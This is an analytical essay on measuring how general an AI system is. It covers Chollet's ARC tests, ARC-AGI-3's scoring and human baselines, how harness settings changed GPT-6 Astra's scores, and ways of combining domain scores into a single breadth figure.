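S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and P is the shortest program that would have done perfectly during practice. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | P) is the length of the shortest program that turns P into S. If P passes the test unaltered, the difficulty is zero. For example, someone who practises adding two-digit numbers and is then tested on more of the same hardly has to generalise. If P is no help, the difficulty is close to 1.

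Chollet divides what people are born with into three kinds. Reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, are too specific to matter unless someone is building an artificial human body, so he sets them aside. He doesn't correct for inborn ways of learning, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. What a test has to control for is inborn knowledge of the world. He takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

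- Objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight and affect one another only by contact.
- Some things are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A fair test would assume this knowledge and nothing else. It couldn't use words, arrows or pictures of cats, since people learn what those mean, or chess, which some people have practised. A machine with less built-in knowledge would be at a disadvantage, and Chollet says a machine with more shouldn't take the test. His test, ARC, consists of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a later version.

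This approach works well for skills like Finnish, which most adults don't have but could learn. The full definition is much harder to apply. H is the same kind of quantity as Legg and Hutter's K, so nobody can compute it in general. A language model has also read so much text before the test that its knowledge is nothing like a newborn's. Its developers may struggle to say which parts of that knowledge help with a given puzzle.

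The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as a sign of intelligence. Learning efficiency is an even poorer measure of breadth. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster but can't yet do most of what the adult does. A machine that needs a million examples to learn each skill would score badly for efficiency but could still acquire an adult's full range of skills. Anyone judging breadth should therefore include both tasks that adults can already do and some unfamiliar tasks with limited practice.

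Chollet's definition also needs weights. It includes a value for each task, which he calls subjective. To measure humanlike intelligence, he would give a high value to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks irrelevant to human life.

### Are humans general?

All of these approaches except Legg and Hutter's normally use tasks that people can do or learn. Yampolskiy objects that this is like a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and humans fail that test. Software can estimate what someone's face looks like from their voice, work out a password from the sound of typing, and predict from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. He thinks people are unlikely ever to learn such things without a computer.

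He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon fitted a baby with a device that rearranged the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

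*On the Measure of Intelligence* gives some experimental evidence. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of thumb based on choosing the farthest point. People are also excellent at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively unable to do it in four.

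Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it. *The Relativity of AGI* similarly argues that human competence reflects one narrow set of surroundings and cultures. If they are right, a list of human tasks measures how closely a machine resembles humans rather than how general it is.

They are right that humans are specialised, and a list of human tasks does measure resemblance to humans, at least in the range of things done. But that resemblance is the standard in the shorthand definition. "As general as a person" means having a range comparable to a person's, not being able to do everything. We call a doctor a general practitioner because she treats a wide variety of complaints, even though she doesn't perform heart surgery.

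Machines can't be general without limit either. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can only do better than chance by making assumptions that suit some problems and not others. Yampolskiy thinks a machine could escape this by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. Majumdar adds that some problems can't be solved by any program, and that once we exclude those, the definition depends entirely on which of the remaining problems we choose. A definition of general intelligence therefore has to specify which tasks count. Chollet agrees that humans are highly specialised, but considers a human frame of reference necessary because human tasks are the only ones we currently know how to define and assess.

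As the objection shows, a machine gets no credit for abilities that no human has, so a system could have a wider range than any person and still fail. Someone who reads "as wide a range" loosely, without requiring the same tasks, would need a list that included things humans can't do. Legg and Hutter's is the only one of the four designed for that, and nobody can calculate it. In practice, the judge has to require the same tasks and report the machine's other abilities separately.

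For a comparison with the average human, it is best to organize the tasks by faculty, with several dissimilar tasks for each. Some should come from ordinary jobs and unpaid life, and others should be new to both the person and the machine. The judge should then recalculate the result with different weights. A system that passes every task the other passes, plus some others, will not rank lower under any set of weights. But if a small change, such as giving arithmetic slightly more weight, reverses the order, neither is clearly broader.

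### Five levels instead of a yes or no

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use five levels of generality rather than a single pass mark. They argue that people need to know how general a system is to make reasonable forecasts of its effects. They include a zero for systems that can't do any task, and rate four systems.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they rate |
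|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to close relatives | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Work in several domains that call for different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Work in most domains of human thought | None |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None |

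An average adult would probably be at G.4, since they can handle most kinds of thinking but not every specialised task. No individual reaches G.5. The shorthand definition of AGI corresponds roughly to G.4, while definitions that require everything any human can do correspond to G.5.

The levels are so coarse that ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at G.3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't say exactly how well a system has to perform in a domain, or how to divide human thought into domains. "Most domains" means little until someone has divided them, and the machine that could only do arithmetic and give directions would seem more or less general depending on the division.

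The scheme separates breadth from other properties that people often include in "AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each system separately for its autonomy, power to affect the world and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Waymo's car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three, although its range is narrower. A regulator can use the breadth rating to decide whether rules for one industry are enough, as they might be for a car, or whether the system could carry risks from one industry into another.

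## Giving the machine and the person a fair test

Comparisons between people and machines are often unfair because the two rarely get a task in the same form. Two people who know the same things will get different marks on an exam if one reads the questions on paper and the other hears them once over a bad telephone line.

### Performance and competence

Linguists and developmental psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines. When a machine fails in a way that no person would, he asks whether the failure reflects a deep difference in ability or only a superficial one.

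Firestone advises putting each side under the other's limits where possible, and otherwise giving each a version of the task that suits it. One of his examples puts people under a machine's limits. Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, sometimes label a meaningless pattern of yellow and black stripes as a school bus. A person would say "stripes", but the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels that may not include that word. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people images of this kind and asked them to guess the machine's label. The participants did better than chance, so the machine's answers were less strange than they looked. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed the results and disputed what they show, although people still scored above chance.

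Another way to make a test fairer is to give the machine human limits. Changes to a picture that are too faint for people to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. The classifier receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas the human eye blurs fine detail. People may avoid this mistake partly because their eyes never detect the change, so a fairer test would blur the picture before giving it to the classifier.

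The human side of a comparison needs checking too. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complains that critics examine machines' results sceptically but pay little attention to how they choose and score the humans. He uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Anyone can excuse a failure by claiming that the competence is there but hidden, so the claim needs evidence. An evaluator can test this claim by changing the condition said to hide the competence and seeing whether performance improves. OpenAI did this in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests.

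### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is ARC Prize's technical report on the test. Chollet started the foundation with Mike Knoop. The test has 135 small computer games, 25 of them public. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

Nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. Like Chollet's earlier puzzles, the games avoid words and familiar symbols, and an easy first level lets the player discover how the controls work. The games wait for each move, so fast reflexes give no advantage.

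The score depends on how many moves the machine needs:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of moves the machine took. Thinking doesn't count as a move, however long it takes. If the baseline is 10 moves, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A machine can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the baseline, but it can't score more than 100 per cent on a game. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

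### Whose results set the baseline

ARC Prize tested people at a centre in San Francisco and has given their number as both 486 and 458. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as members of the general population with various ages, incomes, jobs and levels of education. They had one attempt at each game, and most games had about ten players.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that everyone did. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players of one game finished it, but only two of the 14 players of another did.

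A rule that requires only two successes lets through many games that most people fail. If each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving a game, the chance that at least two out of ten will solve it is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹) = 0.62

A game that four people in five can't finish therefore has a better than even chance of counting as solvable by humans.

The baseline h is also more demanding than an average, because it is the median number of moves among only the people who finished the level. If five out of ten finish, the median finisher is the third best of the ten. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this partly because a single lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that players couldn't match through skill.

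The forum critic momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and AI scores below 1 per cent "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. This is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its rules and the full records of the public games. But momom2 is right that a typical person doesn't score 100 per cent, and put the average between 40 and 80 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates it at 48 per cent from the official gameplay logs.

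Ten players per game is also a small sample. If a share p of n people succeed, the usual margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Six of 12 people finished one public game, so the margin of error is 29 percentage points and the true share could be anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. With 1,000 people, the margin would be about 3 points. The overall figure of 42 per cent is much more precise than the figure for any one game because it is based on 342 attempts.

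Burnell and colleagues ask for a large sample but don't say how large. The size needed depends on the claim being tested. Around 400 people would be enough to estimate a pass rate to within 5 percentage points. Showing that a machine belongs in the top 1 per cent takes many more, because only about one person in 100 is at that level.

How participants are recruited matters as much as how many there are. People who can spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco may be more used to computer games than most of the world's adults, and a larger sample from the same place wouldn't correct for that. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend matching the trials given to people and algorithms and following standard good practice for psychology experiments.

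### Conditions to match or report

Instructions are the easiest condition to match. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to get the same wording and the same worked examples, if any. In ARC-AGI-3, people and models are given the available actions but not the rules. The models are told in their prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win.

People saw coloured pictures, while the models read each screen as text, with a value for each of its 4,096 cells. Both formats contain the same information, but most people would struggle to play from a printout of 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize has some evidence that the format isn't what holds models back. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent when it used a harness built by researchers at Duke University, with the screens still in the same format.

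People had at most 30 minutes for each game. ARC Prize limited the models by moves instead, stopping them when they had used five times the human figure for a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of human testers at about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. An evaluator should report cost because some definitions of AGI require a machine to be cheaper than a worker, although cost doesn't affect whether a system *can* do a task.

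The human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. In a separate trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra had a scratch pad and could run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would patrol. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A fair comparison would need people who could program and had a computer.

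The number of attempts can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds on 30 per cent of its tries has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, since 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. An evaluator who compares the best of five machine runs with one human attempt is mostly measuring the effect of the extra attempts. Burnell and colleagues list randomness between attempts as a source of uncertainty that evaluators should measure.

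Motivation matters because a bored person can fail a task they could easily do. ARC Prize paid its testers between $115 and $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. It also excluded a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but it raises the human results slightly. A machine that stops early should be excluded too only if there is evidence that it could have continued.

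The human testers had never seen the games, but a model may have been trained on similar ones. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier set of puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colour code or named the test. ARC Prize concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It therefore keeps most of the new games private and makes the private games unlike the public ones.

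Engineers can also build the practice into the harness. With the Duke harness that helped it so much on one game, Opus 4.6 still scored 0 per cent on another. Partly for this reason, ARC Prize excludes specially built harnesses from its official scores, because results obtained with them partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official test, and the company looked into why. Its models write out private reasoning before they act. ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning after each move, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character per cell.

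OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's response that leaving out each company's own settings keeps the comparison between models fair. But when Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without its company's settings on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models, and found an even larger gap.

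| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most people quoted 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, the best results in each column, but these come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the results are 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

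Under the standard harness, Astra could still carry forward any notes it wrote. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording, for example, the order in which to lengthen and shorten the parts of a mechanism. These notes were good enough for most games but evidently left out information the model needed later.

In the bottom row of the table, the model's score rose by more than 60 points even though its reasoning effort was set to "none", which presumably left it little private reasoning to keep. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better record of the game rather than from the saved reasoning.

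### Which score is the fair one

People keep their thoughts between moves. Someone who works out on the third move that the blue square opens the door still knows it on the fourth. Under the standard harness, Astra would have that conclusion only if it had written it down or could work it out again. People and machines had the same rules and controls but not the same memory, although ARC Prize wrote that people had the same information and "affordances" as the machines.

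Following Firestone's advice, an evaluator could put people under the same limit by making them play in relay. A new player would take over after every move, with only the recent record and the last player's notes. The group would probably do much worse than one person playing alone, but nobody would conclude that the players were less intelligent.

The higher score is therefore the fairer one for a comparison with people. The standard harness caused the forgetting, which stopped when ARC Prize used settings available to any developer, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in parts. They admit that a model then seems more intelligent when someone improves its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But keeping track of one's own thoughts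 is much more like memory than like using a calculator.

ARC Prize still has good reasons to publish the standard score. Every company's model gets the same interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Knowing what to write down is also a real skill, which nurses use when they hand over patients at the end of a shift. But the human testers never had to play from notes alone, so a machine's difficulty with this doesn't make it less capable than they are.

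Comparisons between models should use the same harness. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Astra had kept its reasoning. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, still a large improvement.

The choice of harness may not change whether Astra beats the *average* human. If OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average tester is about right, Astra beat that average under both harnesses. The estimate comes from the public games, and the human average was probably lower on the set Astra played, which ARC Prize describes as harder for people too. If the average were instead 80 per cent, the top of momom2's range, only Astra's higher score would beat it.

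When it kept its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort also beat the baseline set by people who finished. It used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level on average. This is strong evidence that the model could learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people. It isn't evidence of lasting memory, because the settings preserve what the model learns during a game, not from one week to the next.

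Among later models, GPT-6.2 Astra has a smaller gap between its scores with the two harnesses than GPT-6 Astra had, and Gemini 4 Argon has a larger one. The standard scores below for the three newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
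|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the other, so which model is better at these games depends on how the buyer will run it. The ranking matters little for comparing the models with people, since all four score over 97 per cent in the right-hand column.

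### When a test for people doesn't work on machines

Even under identical conditions, the same score can mean different things for a person and a machine. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program that took IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it began as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. On some of the tests it scored above 100, the human average.

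Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most IQ questions come in a few formats. For a question like "7, 10, 13, 16, ?", the program checked whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, were multiplied by a fixed amount or followed one of a few other rules. For questions that asked for the beginning or end of a word, it searched its list. It couldn't attempt some other formats, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the expected score from random guessing on those.

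The program could do nothing else, whereas a person with the same score could almost certainly follow a story or plan a meal. Its answers were correct and it was tested under the same conditions as people, but its score wasn't evidence of abilities that the test hadn't measured.

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions that people draw from them. An IQ test takes an hour or two and samples very few of the things a person can do. It is informative about the rest only because human abilities correlate. If two abilities have a correlation of r, and someone is z standard deviations above average in the first, the best simple prediction for the second is:

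predicted score = r × z

If the correlation between skill at number series and skill at understanding stories is 0.5, a person who is two standard deviations above average at the first should be about one above average at the second. That correlation comes from testing people. The same prediction would have been completely wrong for Sanghi and Dowe's program, because nothing in its code connected the two skills.

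The same problem can arise between groups of people. Vocabulary is a reasonable sign of reasoning ability among people who grew up with the same language, partly because good reasoners work out more new words from context. It is a poor sign for a recent immigrant who is still learning the language. A language model, by contrast, has an advantage on vocabulary tests because its training text contains nearly every word many times, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that it reasons well.

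Modern models are far broader than the 2003 program, but their abilities can still be as uneven as Chollet's motorbike comparison suggests. In ARC Prize's results, an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5 per cent on the first ARC test, 78.1 per cent on the second and 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who treated the first score as a measure of general learning ability would have badly overestimated how well the model could learn a new game.

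The harness could account for part of that drop, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had scored 97.5 per cent on the first test, and even with its reasoning kept, it scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games of the third.

The same caution applies to Astra's near-perfect score. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that beating the test would not prove that a system is an AGI, and it repeated this after testing Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most jobs. A person who learned 55 strange games in half the usual number of moves could probably also learn to run a shop, but Astra would need a separate test of that ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that some proposed parts of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra.

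## Turning results into a measure of breadth

After the testing, a judge has a long list of results for the machine and for people, and has to turn it into a statement about breadth. The simplest measure is the share of tasks on which the machine does at least as well as the median member of the comparison group. In the earlier formula, this makes the median the score that counts as good enough:

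breadth = (total weight of included tasks with s(x) ≥ m(x)) ÷ (total weight of all included tasks)

Here s(x) is the machine's score on task x, and m(x) is the comparison group's median. The included tasks are those left after the judge removes the bodily ones.

Suppose a judge lists 100 equally weighted tasks, and 30 of them require a body, such as carrying a sofa or tasting soup. The machine has no body, so it fails all 30. It reaches the human median on 60 of the other 70.

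| Tasks the judge counts | Medians reached | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 60% |
| The 70 that need no body | 60 | 86% |

The biological qualification adds 26 points to the machine's score, even though the machine has learned nothing new. Anyone who quotes the 86 per cent should therefore also say how many tasks the judge removed.

### What a randomly chosen person would score

A score of 86 per cent looks as if it falls 14 points short of human level, but most people would score much lower. Half of the comparison group is below the median on any given task, so a person picked at random has about a 50 per cent chance of reaching it. Over 70 tasks, the expected share is:

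(70 × 0.5) ÷ 70 = 50%

The answer is the same for 100 tasks and for any set of weights. It also holds when the tasks are closely related, because correlations change how much people differ but not their average. So the qualification raises the machine from 60 to 86 per cent, while the average person stays at 50. A judge who demands 100 per cent is asking for the composite who reaches the median in everything, which is far more than an average human can do.

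On tasks marked simply right or wrong, the average person reaches the median result more than 50 per cent of the time. If eight people in ten answer a question correctly, the median result is a correct answer, which all eight reach. If only two in ten do, the median result is a wrong answer, which all ten match or beat. The judge can avoid this by using tasks with finely graded scores, or can work out the average person's share from the actual results.

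The judge also needs to know how widely individuals differ. Suppose every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation about composites. With 70 tasks, that calculation compares a person's general ability, G, with 70 independent draws from the same bell curve. G is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so every total from 0 to 70 is equally likely. Eleven of the 71 totals are 60 or more, so about 15 per cent of people would do at least as well as the machine. Fewer people would do so if the correlations were weaker.

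| Correlation between tasks | People who reach at least 60 of 70 medians |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 1 in a billion |
| 0.25 | About 4 in 100 |
| 0.5 | About 15 in 100 |

A judge who has given the same tasks to a sample of people can count how many of them reached the median on 60 tasks, and doesn't have to assume a correlation.

GPT-6 Astra's 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which AGI Society also cites, is already a real figure of this kind. A randomly chosen finisher would beat the median finisher on no more than half the levels, so Astra is far above the typical finisher. However, the figure covers only one kind of task.

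AGI Society also describes a test by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who chose ten very different tasks and would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. As with other pass marks, someone would have to find out how many of the ten tasks an ordinary person can do before calling eight a human standard.

### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* uses a different measure, which adds up points in ten domains drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory arranges human abilities in three tiers, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers built it from more than a century of factor analysis, and most major one-on-one intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

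Each domain is worth 10 points, so a perfect total is 100 per cent.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
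| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
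| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

People quote GPT-5's total as either 57 or 58 per cent, and *A Definition of AGI* contains both figures. Its summary table gives the model 5 points for working memory, which brings the total to 58. The detailed results give 2 points for text, 1 for images and 1 for combining senses, which makes 4 for working memory and 57 overall. The paper's website also gives 57, which is the better figure.

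The framework is a list of tasks and pass marks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model against it. To get both points for science, a model needs a 5, the top mark, in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. It gets all 3 points for writing if it scores four out of six on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. A model can use a search engine for questions about current affairs, but not for questions of common sense. Evaluators should also reword questions, in case the model has memorised the answers. Passing an existing benchmark is usually necessary for a point, but not sufficient.

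These pass marks are much higher than the human median. According to the paper, a 5 on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better among test-takers, most of whom had chosen to study the subject at an advanced level. A typical adult might well finish far below 100 per cent on questions as specialised as those on sulfur tetrafluoride and contrapposto, although Todd writes that 100 per cent "represents the human level" and most readers would take it that way. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without one, we can't tell from GPT-5's 57 per cent whether the model was broader or narrower than the average person.

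Equal weights also don't give every ability equal influence on the total, because some abilities affect scores in several domains. Eight of the 10 points for working memory require a model to handle sounds or images, so a system that could do neither would lose at least 28 points, plus some for speed. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe a similar overlap between vision and reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual-pattern intelligence test, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott conclude that the models mostly had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. A weakness in vision can therefore lower a model's scores in at least four domains.

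Both sets of scores are now out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project's website still listed no newer model. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is good evidence of progress, but those 12.5 points cannot be converted into points on the ten domains.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a public model would score above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance that one would by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers later reshared his article with Hiscott, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident in this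 forecast.

### A percentile for each faculty

Burnell and colleagues' protocol for DeepMind avoids the question of what 100 per cent means, because it compares the machine with people directly. It has three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each of the ten faculties.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

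Each task should target a specific ability. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and should range from easy to very hard for people. They should also vary in format, because both people and machines can do unusually well or badly on one kind of question. An independent third party should check the tasks and the results.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and one above the median in all ten to do well in many. They write that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten "can match almost anyone" in the sample. This is roughly right, because at most 1 per cent of people beat such a system in each faculty. Even if these were different people every time, only 10 per cent of the sample would beat it in at least one faculty.

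Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate, and one exceptional volunteer could change that score.

To place a system on the human scale, evaluators first need one score per faculty for every person and machine. They could average the results of the tasks, but Burnell and colleagues think a statistical method called item response theory might be more reliable. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form:

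chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73 per cent chance. Evaluators can use the formula to compare people who answered different questions.

This version assumes that a question that is hard for one test-taker is hard for all. The assumption is reasonable for people but risky for a machine with uneven abilities, which may solve the hardest questions and fail some of the easiest. Evaluators should check that the machine's pattern of right and wrong answers fits the model before trusting its estimated ability.

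The paper profiles hypothetical systems because good tests for many of the faculties did not exist yet. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties, out of ten, where testing had the largest gaps: learning, attention, social cognition, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which includes knowing what one doesn't know.

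### Nine domains at 100 and one at 0

Ten percentiles don't fit in a headline, so people tend to combine them. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage. There are three common ways to turn its ten scores into one:

- The mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 90.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which gives 0, because any number times 0 is 0.
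- The minimum is the lowest score, which is also 0.

The table compares this system with four others.

| Scores in the ten domains | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 1 |
| All ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All ten at 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All ten at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A system that can't form memories can have the same mean score, 90 per cent, as one that is good at everything. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system with this total and zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and recommends publishing the full profile along with the total.

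The other two methods have a worse fault, which is that they rank a system that can do almost nothing above one that is excellent in nine domains but scores 0 for memory. The geometric mean is also unstable near zero. Raising the second system's memory score from 0 to 1 raises its geometric mean from 0 to 63, and few tests are accurate enough to distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1.

The full profile avoids all these problems but doesn't always produce a ranking. A reader comparing the first system with the one that scores 50 in every domain has to decide whether memory matters for their purpose. Someone who wants a translator might choose the first, while someone who wants an assistant for the next five years might choose the second.

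### Fourati's replacement for the mean

Instead of choosing one method, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages over a range of them. The measure uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

The s's are the ten domain scores, and lowering p reduces how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p goes to negative infinity. For two scores of 100 and 25, these four values are 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

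Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1, which gives the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. The results below use the scores in *A Definition of AGI*, with the total of 58 for GPT-5.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

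GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. The mean is 16 only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks, so that the formula works for all values of p. If the replacement were a thousand times smaller, the mean would be 8.

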